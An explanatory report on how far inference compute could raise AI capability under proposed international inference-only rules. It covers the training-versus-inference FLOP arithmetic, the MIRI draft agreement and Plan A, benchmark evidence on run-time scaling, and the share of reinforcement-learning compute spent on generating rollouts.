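# Inference compute as a route to AI capability gains under inference-only rules

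## What does it mean to allow AI chips for inference only?

An inference-only rule lets computer chips run existing AI models but forbids or caps the use of those chips to train new or better ones. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements, chiefly between the United States and China, meant to slow or halt the development of more capable AI without switching off the services people already use. Much of AI's progress has come from ever larger training runs, so a cap on training would limit capability, but only partly. A model that gets more time to reason often gives better answers, and those answers can be used to train another model. How much capability could still grow under such a rule depends on what a chip does when it runs a model and how that differs from training one.

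### Running a model and training it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, most of which are arranged in matrices (rectangular grids). To produce the next token, the chip turns the text so far into lists of numbers and multiplies them by these matrices, layer after layer, until the last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. Inference consists only of forward passes, which leave the parameters unchanged.

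Training adds a backward pass. The chip first runs a forward pass on text whose next token is already known and compares the model's probabilities with that token to calculate the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The training software shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves to the next batch of text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a scorer grades the attempt, ends in the same sort of update but uses the grade in place of the right answer. A training run is any computation that changes a model's parameters, whether in pre-training, the long first run over a huge amount of text, or in post-training, the later work on a model that already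 functions.

### Why training on a token costs three times as much

The standard unit for this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W to produce y = Wx. Each number in W is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Since nearly all of a model's parameters are in matrices like W, a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

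The backward pass has two products of that size to work out in every layer. One is the gradient for W itself, which the software needs in order to update the layer. The other is the gradient for x, which carries the error back to the layer before. Each takes another 2 FLOP per parameter, so the backward pass costs about 4N, and the two totals are:

- generating or reading one token: about 2N FLOP
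- training on one token: about 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP

The update adds very little to this, because the software applies it once per batch and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

N here means active parameters. Many large models contain separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the parameters in the other experts add no arithmetic for that token. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the text, which grows with the length of the text and can become substantial for very long ones. Because the rule counts arithmetic rather than time, it doesn't imply that a chip can write three tokens in the time it takes to train on one. A chip that writes text one token after another has to fetch the parameters from memory at every step and is often idle while it waits for them, whereas training processes many tokens together.

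Under the rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token and 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP to train on one. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it could therefore train on about 1.7 trillion tokens or generate about 5 trillion.

### Why copies in training have to talk to each other

A single chip would take too long to finish a large training run, so developers train many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different share of the text. Each copy computes its own gradient. If each applied only that gradient, the copies would diverge, and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models rather than a single well-trained one. So the copies ordinarily pool their gradients and all make the same update before continuing. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each copy has about 200 gigabytes of gradient to share at each step, and a run has many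 thousands of steps.

Unlike copies of a model in training, copies that only run inference don't need to exchange data with each other, because their parameters stay fixed. One can answer a question about tax law while another writes code. Their inputs and outputs are text, a few kilobytes for a typical exchange. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that together hold a single copy still trade intermediate results constantly, as they do in training. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training benefits greatly from having its chips in one data centre, while developers can spread inference over many places much more easily.

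### Why keep the chips running at all?

A strict cap on training would leave a country with far more AI chips than the permitted training could use. There is a serious case for destroying the surplus. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a government that decided to flout an agreement might move quickly if it still had the chips, leaving others little time to respond. If the chips and their supply chain were gone, it might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

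They still choose to keep the chips, to preserve the use of AI models that are already safe. They describe this choice as a balance between political viability and effectiveness, and acknowledge that they may not have struck it perfectly. They are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would be enough to stop a rogue state.

Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, gives more weight to companies' revenue. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, he expects AI companies to be extremely powerful by the time two governments need to verify a deal, and to fight hard against any plan that cuts off their main source of revenue. He proposes that the US government start funding the development of a retrofitting package now, which a data centre could install so that its chips run only models from an approved list and cannot train. Trials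 would start in small American data centres. Later, regulation could require new sites to be ready for fast conversion, and an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors would convert them if a deal were reached. This is a good argument that companies would tolerate an inference-only rule, but it has little bearing on how much they could achieve under one.

Whether an inference-only rule is enough depends on which models exist when it begins. Scher and his co-authors write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They say the same of a model that could automate a substantial part of AI research, because it could speed the discovery of more efficient algorithms and so make up for the missing hardware. Their framework concentrates on training, and they say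 that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. The case for leaving the chips on therefore weakens with every more capable model that developers finish before an agreement takes effect.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Technical Governance Team published the draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body under them would do the daily work. The core of the draft is a set of thresholds on the computation used in a training run, a term defined broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The last column of the table below applies the 6N rule to a model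 with 100 billion active parameters.

| Computation | Rule in the MIRI draft | Tokens of training it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about 17 billion |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only | About 17 billion to 1.7 trillion |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than about 1.7 trillion |
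| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than about 170 billion |

The ban on training starts a little below the mid-2025 frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they consider near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. They wanted a margin because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Computation is a proxy for capability that inspectors can measure. The technical body could grant exceptions, some of them above the limit, for uses such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

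The lower cap on post-training addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained an estimated 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the parameters of many of them to the public. An agreement cannot stop people from running the released models, but it can try to stop anyone from improving them much. The draft therefore treats any training on a model that predates the agreement as post-training, with a limit ten times lower.

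Limits on computation require rules about chips, and the draft measures chip capacity in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move to a declared facility within 120 days and stay open to monitoring there. Links faster than 25 gigabits per second between servers are one of the things that make separate machines count as one cluster. Sixteen H100s would need around a week to reach the 10²² mark but about two years to reach 10²⁴, which is why the draft can leave small clusters unmonitored.

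None of these thresholds applies to inference. A company could use 10²⁴ FLOP every day to answer its customers' questions without approaching a limit. The drafters recognize that a fixed cap on FLOP does not fix capability, since better algorithms get more out of the same computation. They cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the limit could achieve what would take nine times as much computation today. This is one of their reasons for restricting AI research along with training, a step they concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. They warn that a single invention can bring about two years of progress at once, and that a wholly different approach to AI might need far less computation. They also cite OpenAI's o-series, models that reason at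 length before they answer, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. They think the agreement would probably still suffice if governments acted soon.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, then published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

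Plan A is at most partly a proposal for inference-only data centres, though it is often cited as one. The fullest outline outside the scenario itself is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text and stresses that the post is personal opinion. In that outline, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side may audit. Existing companies keep training models in these centres, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together, at the same rate. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most gifted humans, and for roughly ten years they use enormous numbers of these AIs to work on making more powerful systems safe and on most other problems.

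People in the group's circle describe inference-only equipment as a tool for the early stages. Marsh's retrofitting package appeared on the AI Futures blog before Plan A did, with a note that most of the staff tentatively agreed with the post. In their notes on an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the things engineers should be building now. They also mention a milder measure, a budget that would reserve, for instance, 80% of a company's computing for customers and leave 20% for research and development. *total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post on the scenario, describes a crude stopgap deal that the governments make in a hurry and later replace with a sturdier regime. An inference-only rule would suit such a stopgap, because inspectors would have a simpler question to answer than whether a given model is under an agreed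 ceiling.

The MIRI draft allows inference to continue after the dangerous activity has stopped, in the hope that it stays harmless. Plan A, by contrast, counts on inference being powerful. It calls for a decade of work by AIs at the level of top human experts, with capability held at that ceiling, and so bets that a fixed generation of models can get a great deal done by running in large numbers. If that bet is sound, it is also a reason to worry about the inference that the MIRI draft allows.

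### Inference for users and inference for training

Ord (2025), in an updated version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes two uses of additional inference, which lets us sort these cases. A developer can use it at deployment to improve the answer to a particular request. Or the developer can use it during training, by letting the model work longer than it normally would, collecting the improved results, and training a model on them. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have made o3 this way, with training data from many runs of the earlier o1.

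Inference that serves users and inference that produces training data are hard to tell apart on the chip. Both consist of forward passes at about 2N FLOP a token, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem is the same text whether a student reads it or a later model learns from it. An inference-only rule does not restrict the first use, and it restricts the second only at the last step, when someone wants to change a model's parameters. By then the most compute-intensive part of the work may be over. A company could also store solutions and scores for years and train on them in whatever small runs the rule allows, or in a large run if the agreement collapsed.

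Five routes to greater capability run through inference, and they differ in how much training they need at the end:

- Longer reasoning at run time, in which a fixed model spends more tokens or more attempts on each task, needs no training afterwards.
- Reinforcement-learning rollouts, the attempts that a model generates for a scorer to grade, make the model better only when a training run adjusts its parameters to the grades.
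- Synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model has produced for teaching purposes, has no effect on capability until somebody trains a model on it.
- Distillation needs training by definition, since a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, although the teacher itself does nothing but inference.
- Research agents, AI systems that plan, code and test research ideas over many steps, can do much of their searching without any training, and whether their discoveries need it depends on what they find: a better way to run an existing model works at once, while a better way to train needs a training run to pay off.

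## How much more can a fixed model do when it is given more computing at run time?

A company that is not allowed to change a model's parameters can still decide how much compute the model uses on each task. At about 2N FLOP per token, an answer that takes 10,000 tokens to work out takes a hundred times as much compute as one that takes 100, on the same chips and with the same parameters. Developers can use the extra tokens to improve answers in several ways.

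### Longer reasoning, more attempts, search and agents

The simplest way to use more computing at run time is to let the model write out its reasoning. If it has to answer a long calculation immediately, it must do all the work in a few passes through its layers. If it writes the steps first, each step can build on the last, and the model can revisit a step that turned out wrong. OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models that work this way, in late 2024. A model needs training to reason well at length, but after that an operator can raise the limit on its reasoning without changing its parameters.

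An operator can also have the model attempt the task many times. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a problem with p = 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Solving a problem takes roughly 1/p attempts. So if a test has about as many problems with p between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of new ones. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that on real tests the share of problems with at least one correct attempt often rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, across four powers of ten.

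A correct attempt is only useful if somebody can pick it out. The operator can run tests on a computer program and use software to check every step of a formal proof. Neither option exists for a legal opinion, so the operator can instead take the most common answer or ask a model to judge which is best, but both methods sometimes select a wrong answer.

Search programs evaluate attempts before they are complete. The best-known method is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind used in its game-playing system AlphaZero. The neural network suggests likely moves and estimates who is winning. The search program uses those estimates to decide which lines of play to follow further, and it calls the network again at every new position. A method called Tree of Thoughts does much the same with steps of written reasoning instead of moves.

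Agent software lets a model work for hours by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. Eventually the text grows too long for the model to read. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) built a set-up at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that handles this limit. When the text reaches 130,000 tokens, the software has the model summarise the earlier work and continue from the summary. The model can also submit up to 999 answers to the same task, revising as it goes.

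### How much training can run-time compute replace?

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much less training a model would need for the same performance if it used more computing each time it ran. The same estimates show how much extra training a fixed model would appear to have had if it were given more computing at run time.

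| Kind of task | Run-time compute multiplied by | Same effect as multiplying training compute by |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or very narrow skills | 10 to 100 | About 10 |
| Tasks with a chain of reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 | About 100 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 10,000 |

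The last row is based largely on AlphaCode, a program-writing system that DeepMind described in 2022. If AlphaCode may submit every program it generates, and one correct program is enough, more attempts keep helping. If a filter must first choose ten programs to submit, extra attempts eventually stop helping, because the filter doesn't always choose well. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that, with the filter, extra computing at run time can replace at most a 10-fold increase in training compute, and that this takes about 28 times as much computing at run time. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how hard it is to check the programs.

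Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the large numbers because they had extended their fitted curve over twice the range that the data covered. In results from Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, the gains levelled off even with unlimited submissions. In the board game Hex, more search made up for less training only until play was nearly perfect. Different methods can add up if they work in different ways, and Villalobos and Atkinson thought combinations might reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but they didn't expect any combination to span more than three or four powers of ten. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Train once, deploy many*, also describes the exchange as working only within a limited span, often a few powers of ten. The 2023 work predates reasoning models, and for lack of data it gave no figure for written reasoning, the method that o1 made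 central a year later.

### Test scores and token counts since 2024

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) supplies some of the missing figures. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow of the MIRI team behind the draft agreement, to find out whether reasoning models would undermine the agreement's thresholds. He matched public test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train each model. Most of the analysis uses four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), expert questions across many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

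Scores rise with the number of tokens and then flatten or fall. This holds for models from before reasoning models appeared and from every half-year since. But the point at which scores flatten has moved, and on most of the tests the best-scoring model of each half-year used more tokens than its predecessors. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

From the same data, Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) more inference compute. The estimate is based on a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, which models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300 tokens and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP reached with 1.6 million. But that is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. An increase of 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens.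 Perhaps "14 times" was miswritten as "1.4 orders". Both factors fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated, but the correct one makes run-time compute a better substitute for training than the post's figure implies.

Even 14 is a loose estimate. It comes from one score on one test, and it measures tokens rather than FLOP. Models with less training usually have fewer active parameters, so each of their tokens tends to take less compute. The two groups also contain different models, so the figure doesn't show what happens when one model gets 14 times as many tokens.

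A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day with public parameters. The smaller model has 3.6 billion active parameters and took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The larger has 5.1 billion and took about 4.9 × 10²⁴, nine times as much, so the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ falls between them. Both can be set to reason briefly or at length. The larger model scored higher on every test at every comparable number of tokens, but the gains from longer reasoning varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as steeply with the logarithm of tokens as the smaller model's did. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. Each slope is based on only two points, the low and high reasoning settings, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

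The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests. If the model with less training gains little from extra tokens on hard tasks, then extra tokens seem to replace training least effectively on those tasks. Ruiloba Portilla draws the opposite conclusion from this result, that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks.

### Could a model under the limit perform like one far above it?

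This analysis was prompted by a worry Ord raised in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if its inference compute were multiplied by 10,000. He used a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as a 10^0.7-fold (about fivefold) increase in training compute. By that rule, 10,000 times more inference has the same effect as about 630 times more training compute, which is close to the thousandfold gain in his example.

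Ruiloba Portilla's figures are consistent with the rule. An exchange rate of 1.4 is about the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7, and at the corrected rate of 1.16, a 10,000-fold increase in inference would equal a nearly 3,000-fold increase in training compute. The two differ on how far inference can substitute for training before the gains stop. The GPQA figure covers only one step, from 10²⁵ down to 10²⁴, and the curves flatten on the same four tests. For reasoning tasks whose answers are hard to check, the 2023 estimates support a gain of about a hundredfold, which would bring a 10²⁴ model to the level of a 10²⁶ model. A thousandfold gain appears only where answers are easy to check, and requires at least 100,000 times the inference.

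Ord names plateaus as the main limitation, but he expected developers to push them back quickly. His evidence was that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much computation as the small model o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and was still improving. But o3 and o1-mini are different models with different training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much either would gain from more computation. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* also compares different models, noting that DeepSeek-R1 matched o1's reported performance after only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Both models reason at length before they answer, so the match is better evidence that DeepSeek trained efficiently than that run-time compute made up for missing training.

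So a jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ across the board looks unlikely with the methods tested so far. Ruiloba Portilla says his results "slightly undermine" the worry, and "slightly" seems right, because a gain of ten to a hundred times is large compared with the threefold gap between the MIRI draft's limit and DeepSeek-V3. An operator under an inference-only rule would also probably not start from a model at the limit, because it could amplify the strongest model that already existed.

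### What models do with millions of tokens

Nearly all of Ruiloba Portilla's evidence comes from questions that a model answers in one go. McFadyen and colleagues tested agents with far larger token budgets. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and added AISI's results on hacking tasks, where some attempts reached 100 million tokens. The table shows the gains from these larger budgets over those that evaluators normally use. The last column shows the results when the same total budget was split into ten shorter attempts instead of one long one, with a task counted as solved if any attempt solved it.

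| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget (percentage points) | Gain from splitting it into ten attempts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
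| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens for those tests. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and results differed widely between models.

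Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need, and found that a task ten times as long takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task millions, which is a steeper rise than its fitted curve shows.) The Last Ones, a simulated network attack in AISI's tests, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the token limit for hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models complete four times out of five rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

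That is a large gain for little computing. Fifty million tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters take at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a training run at the MIRI limit. An operator with a big data centre could use this much computing on each of a great many tasks at once.

Unsolved mathematics problems are a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them so that a human solution to any one would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. They had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247. Four other recent models,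 including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. It disproved Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931, in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. The other two cost $363 and $617, and each was solved in only one of three attempts. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Everything together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the original run. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of spending more, because some of the money went on solving the same problems again and the agent software varied between attempts.

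Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier result by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Crediting these solutions to run-time compute would require knowing which model produced each proof and how much compute it used.

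### Which tasks gain most, and why the gains stop

The gains are largest where an agent can check whether it is right, for example by running code against tests or seeing whether an attempted break-in works. On Humanity's Last Exam, which gives no such feedback, McFadyen and colleagues tried telling the models after each submission whether it was correct. Repeated submissions then added 25 points, compared with 9 when the models had to judge their own answers. The AISI results fit Ord's rule of thumb that inference compute helps most with tasks that take people a long time and methodical thought. It helps least with questions that depend on whether the model already knows a fact.

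Sometimes the gains stop because the model can't produce the right answer, however many attempts it makes. Perhaps more often, each attempt has a small chance of being right, but the attempts aren't independent. When models got no feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on every test except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer, usually with most of its budget unused.

In other cases the model finds the right answer but doesn't keep it. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for the best answer in each run. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. This also explains why HealthBench gains 28 points from ten attempts in the table above but almost nothing from one longer attempt. The model produces good answers, but somebody has to recognise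 them. In a small trial, a model acting as judge recovered much of the loss on some tests. The judge can also be a fixed model, so an operator could delay this kind of plateau without any training.

Even where there is no plateau, each further gain takes more compute. AISI found that on its hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the score, so going from 60% to 80% might multiply the budget by as much as going from 40% to 60% did. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that this matters less than it seems because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls so fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that this cost falls by a median factor of 73 a year on one index of tests. But that figure tracks the cheapest model able to reach each score, which is usually a new one. Under a strict inference-only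 rule there would be few new models, and the fall would depend mostly on better chips and software.

Much of the skill in using a large budget also comes from training. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. The newer models gained less from separate attempts and more from a single long one. McFadyen and colleagues kept their agent software simple, so they regard their results as a lower bound. Better software might give an old model some of the newer models' skill, but the evidence for that is thin so far. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent helpers, a persistent memory and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, although an earlier test on different open conjectures had found that neither the more elaborate agent nor the library improved on a basic loop with a few tools.

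## How much of reinforcement learning is inference?

Models learn to use large token budgets largely through reinforcement learning, and much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference. The model attempts a task many times, and a scorer grades the attempts, before the parameters are updated. An inference-only rule restricts the parameter updates, so its effect depends on how the compute is split between making the attempts and learning from them.

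### One turn of the loop

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a convenient example because its developer published the settings. DeepSeek made it from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked solutions. In the account that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives, one turn of the loop had these steps:

1. The training software drew 512 questions in mathematics, programming and logic.
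2. The current model wrote 16 answers to each question, 8,192 in all, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer (later 65,536). These answers are the rollouts, and writing them takes only forward passes.
3. A scorer graded every answer. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the known one, and for code it ran tests. Where no such check exists, developers often use a second model as the judge, which means more inference.
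4. The training software worked out which answers to encourage. It subtracted the average grade for the question from each answer's grade and divided by the standard deviation, which gives a number called the advantage. It then ran forward and backward passes on the answers, making the tokens in those with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek split the 8,192 answers into 16 groups and updated the parameters once on each group.
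5. The training software sent the new parameters to the software that generates answers, and the next turn began. *Jet-RL* (2026) explains that the two jobs typically use different programs, one built for writing text quickly and the other for training.

Suppose a right answer is graded 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right. The average grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though the chips have generated all 16 answers.

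DeepSeek made 10,400 updates this way, which comes to 650 turns of the loop and about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Generation's share of the arithmetic

Generating a token with an N-parameter model takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes about 6N. If the trainer uses each generated token k times on average, generation accounts for 2/(2 + 6k) of the total compute.

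| How much of the generated text the trainer uses | Training FLOP per generated token | Generation's share of all FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, twice | 12N | 14% |
| All of it, once | 6N | 25% |
| One rollout in three | 2N | 50% |
| One rollout in ten | 0.6N | 77% |
| One rollout in a hundred | 0.06N | 97% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained once on each answer, which puts it in the 25% row. Generation's true share was probably a little lower, because the method also runs every answer through an earlier copy of the model, to keep the current version from drifting too far from that copy. DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 updates. This extra step takes another 2N, which lowers generation's share to 20%. But the step is also a forward pass, so forward passes outside the update make up 40% of the compute.

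Developers discard rollouts mainly when all the answers to a question get the same grade. If the model has a chance p of solving a question, all 16 answers fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. At p = 1%, that happens 85% of the time, and if the trainer skips the questions whose answers all fail, generation takes 69% of the FLOP. At p = 0.1%, it happens 98% of the time and generation takes about 95%. Measured in FLOP, reinforcement learning on very hard tasks is therefore almost entirely inference.

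Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, used this sort of filtering for a model with 32 billion parameters. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe first removing problems that were too easy or too hard for a smaller model, then generating answers during the run until they had a full batch of questions with mixed grades. They report that generation took 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, or 82% of the total (elsewhere they round the ratio to four). By the formula above, a ratio of 4.5 means that the trainer used only about one generated token in 13 or 14. That is a lot to discard, so part of the ratio may come from work that the formula leaves out. They expect generation's share to grow as models take on harder problems and fewer rollouts contain anything to learn from.

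### Why generation takes even more of the chips' time

A chip is idle more often when generating answers than when training, because it has to wait for the parameters and the stored results for all earlier tokens to arrive from memory. Generating many answers at once lets the chip use each read of the parameters for all of them, but *SortedRL* (2026) still identifies memory speed as the main limit on generation.

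Answers also differ in length, and in the simplest version of the loop the update has to wait for the longest one. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed a batch written by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Half of the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. In the runs that *BatchGen* (2026) examined, the last eight or fewer answers, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30% to 80% of the generation time, while most of the chips were idle.

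Developers can avoid some of the waiting by giving generation and training separate chips that work at the same time. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) did this in *INTELLECT-3* for Prime Intellect's next large model, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Their software starts a new answer whenever a set of answers is complete, and it loads new parameters while the model is partway through an answer. Each step took more than twice as long without those mid-answer updates. With the updates, the best division they found still used 44 machines for generation and 16 for training.

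In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 of their 80 chips for generation and the other 16 for training. If they had trained once on every answer, generation would have taken a quarter of the arithmetic, and each training chip would have done about 12 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip. The real gap was somewhat smaller because they dropped questions on which every answer got the same grade.

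Reports from 2026 give similar shares of time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey with co-authors at Huawei, cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. Its own tests, which used the shorter answers typical of a commercial service, gave lower shares. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% for four training methods, in experiments with a very small model.

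| Source | What it measured | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | FLOP, 32-billion-parameter model | 80–82% |
| Senghaas and colleagues | Machines, model with 12 billion active parameters | 73% |
| Khatri and colleagues | Chips, 8-billion-parameter model | 80% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Time per step, ordinary answers and longer reasoning | 49% and 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Time per step, 7-billion-parameter model | 58–71% |
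| *SRT* | Training time, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 65% |
| *SortedRL* | Computing resources, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
| *BatchGen* | Training time | 60–80% |

None of these figures was measured on a leading commercial model. DeepSeek's come closest, but they combine generation with updates. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek-R1, its more polished successor, took about another 41,000 chip-hours, plus 5,000 to create example data. Because answers could be up to 65,536 tokens long, generation probably took well over half of the time on R1-Zero, but at most a quarter of the arithmetic.

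### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent over 400,000 chip-hours finding out how a model's score depends on the amount of reinforcement learning. They trained on mathematics problems and tested the model on 1,000 others from the same collection. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the middle of the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000. The ceiling was 64.5% and B was 1.70.

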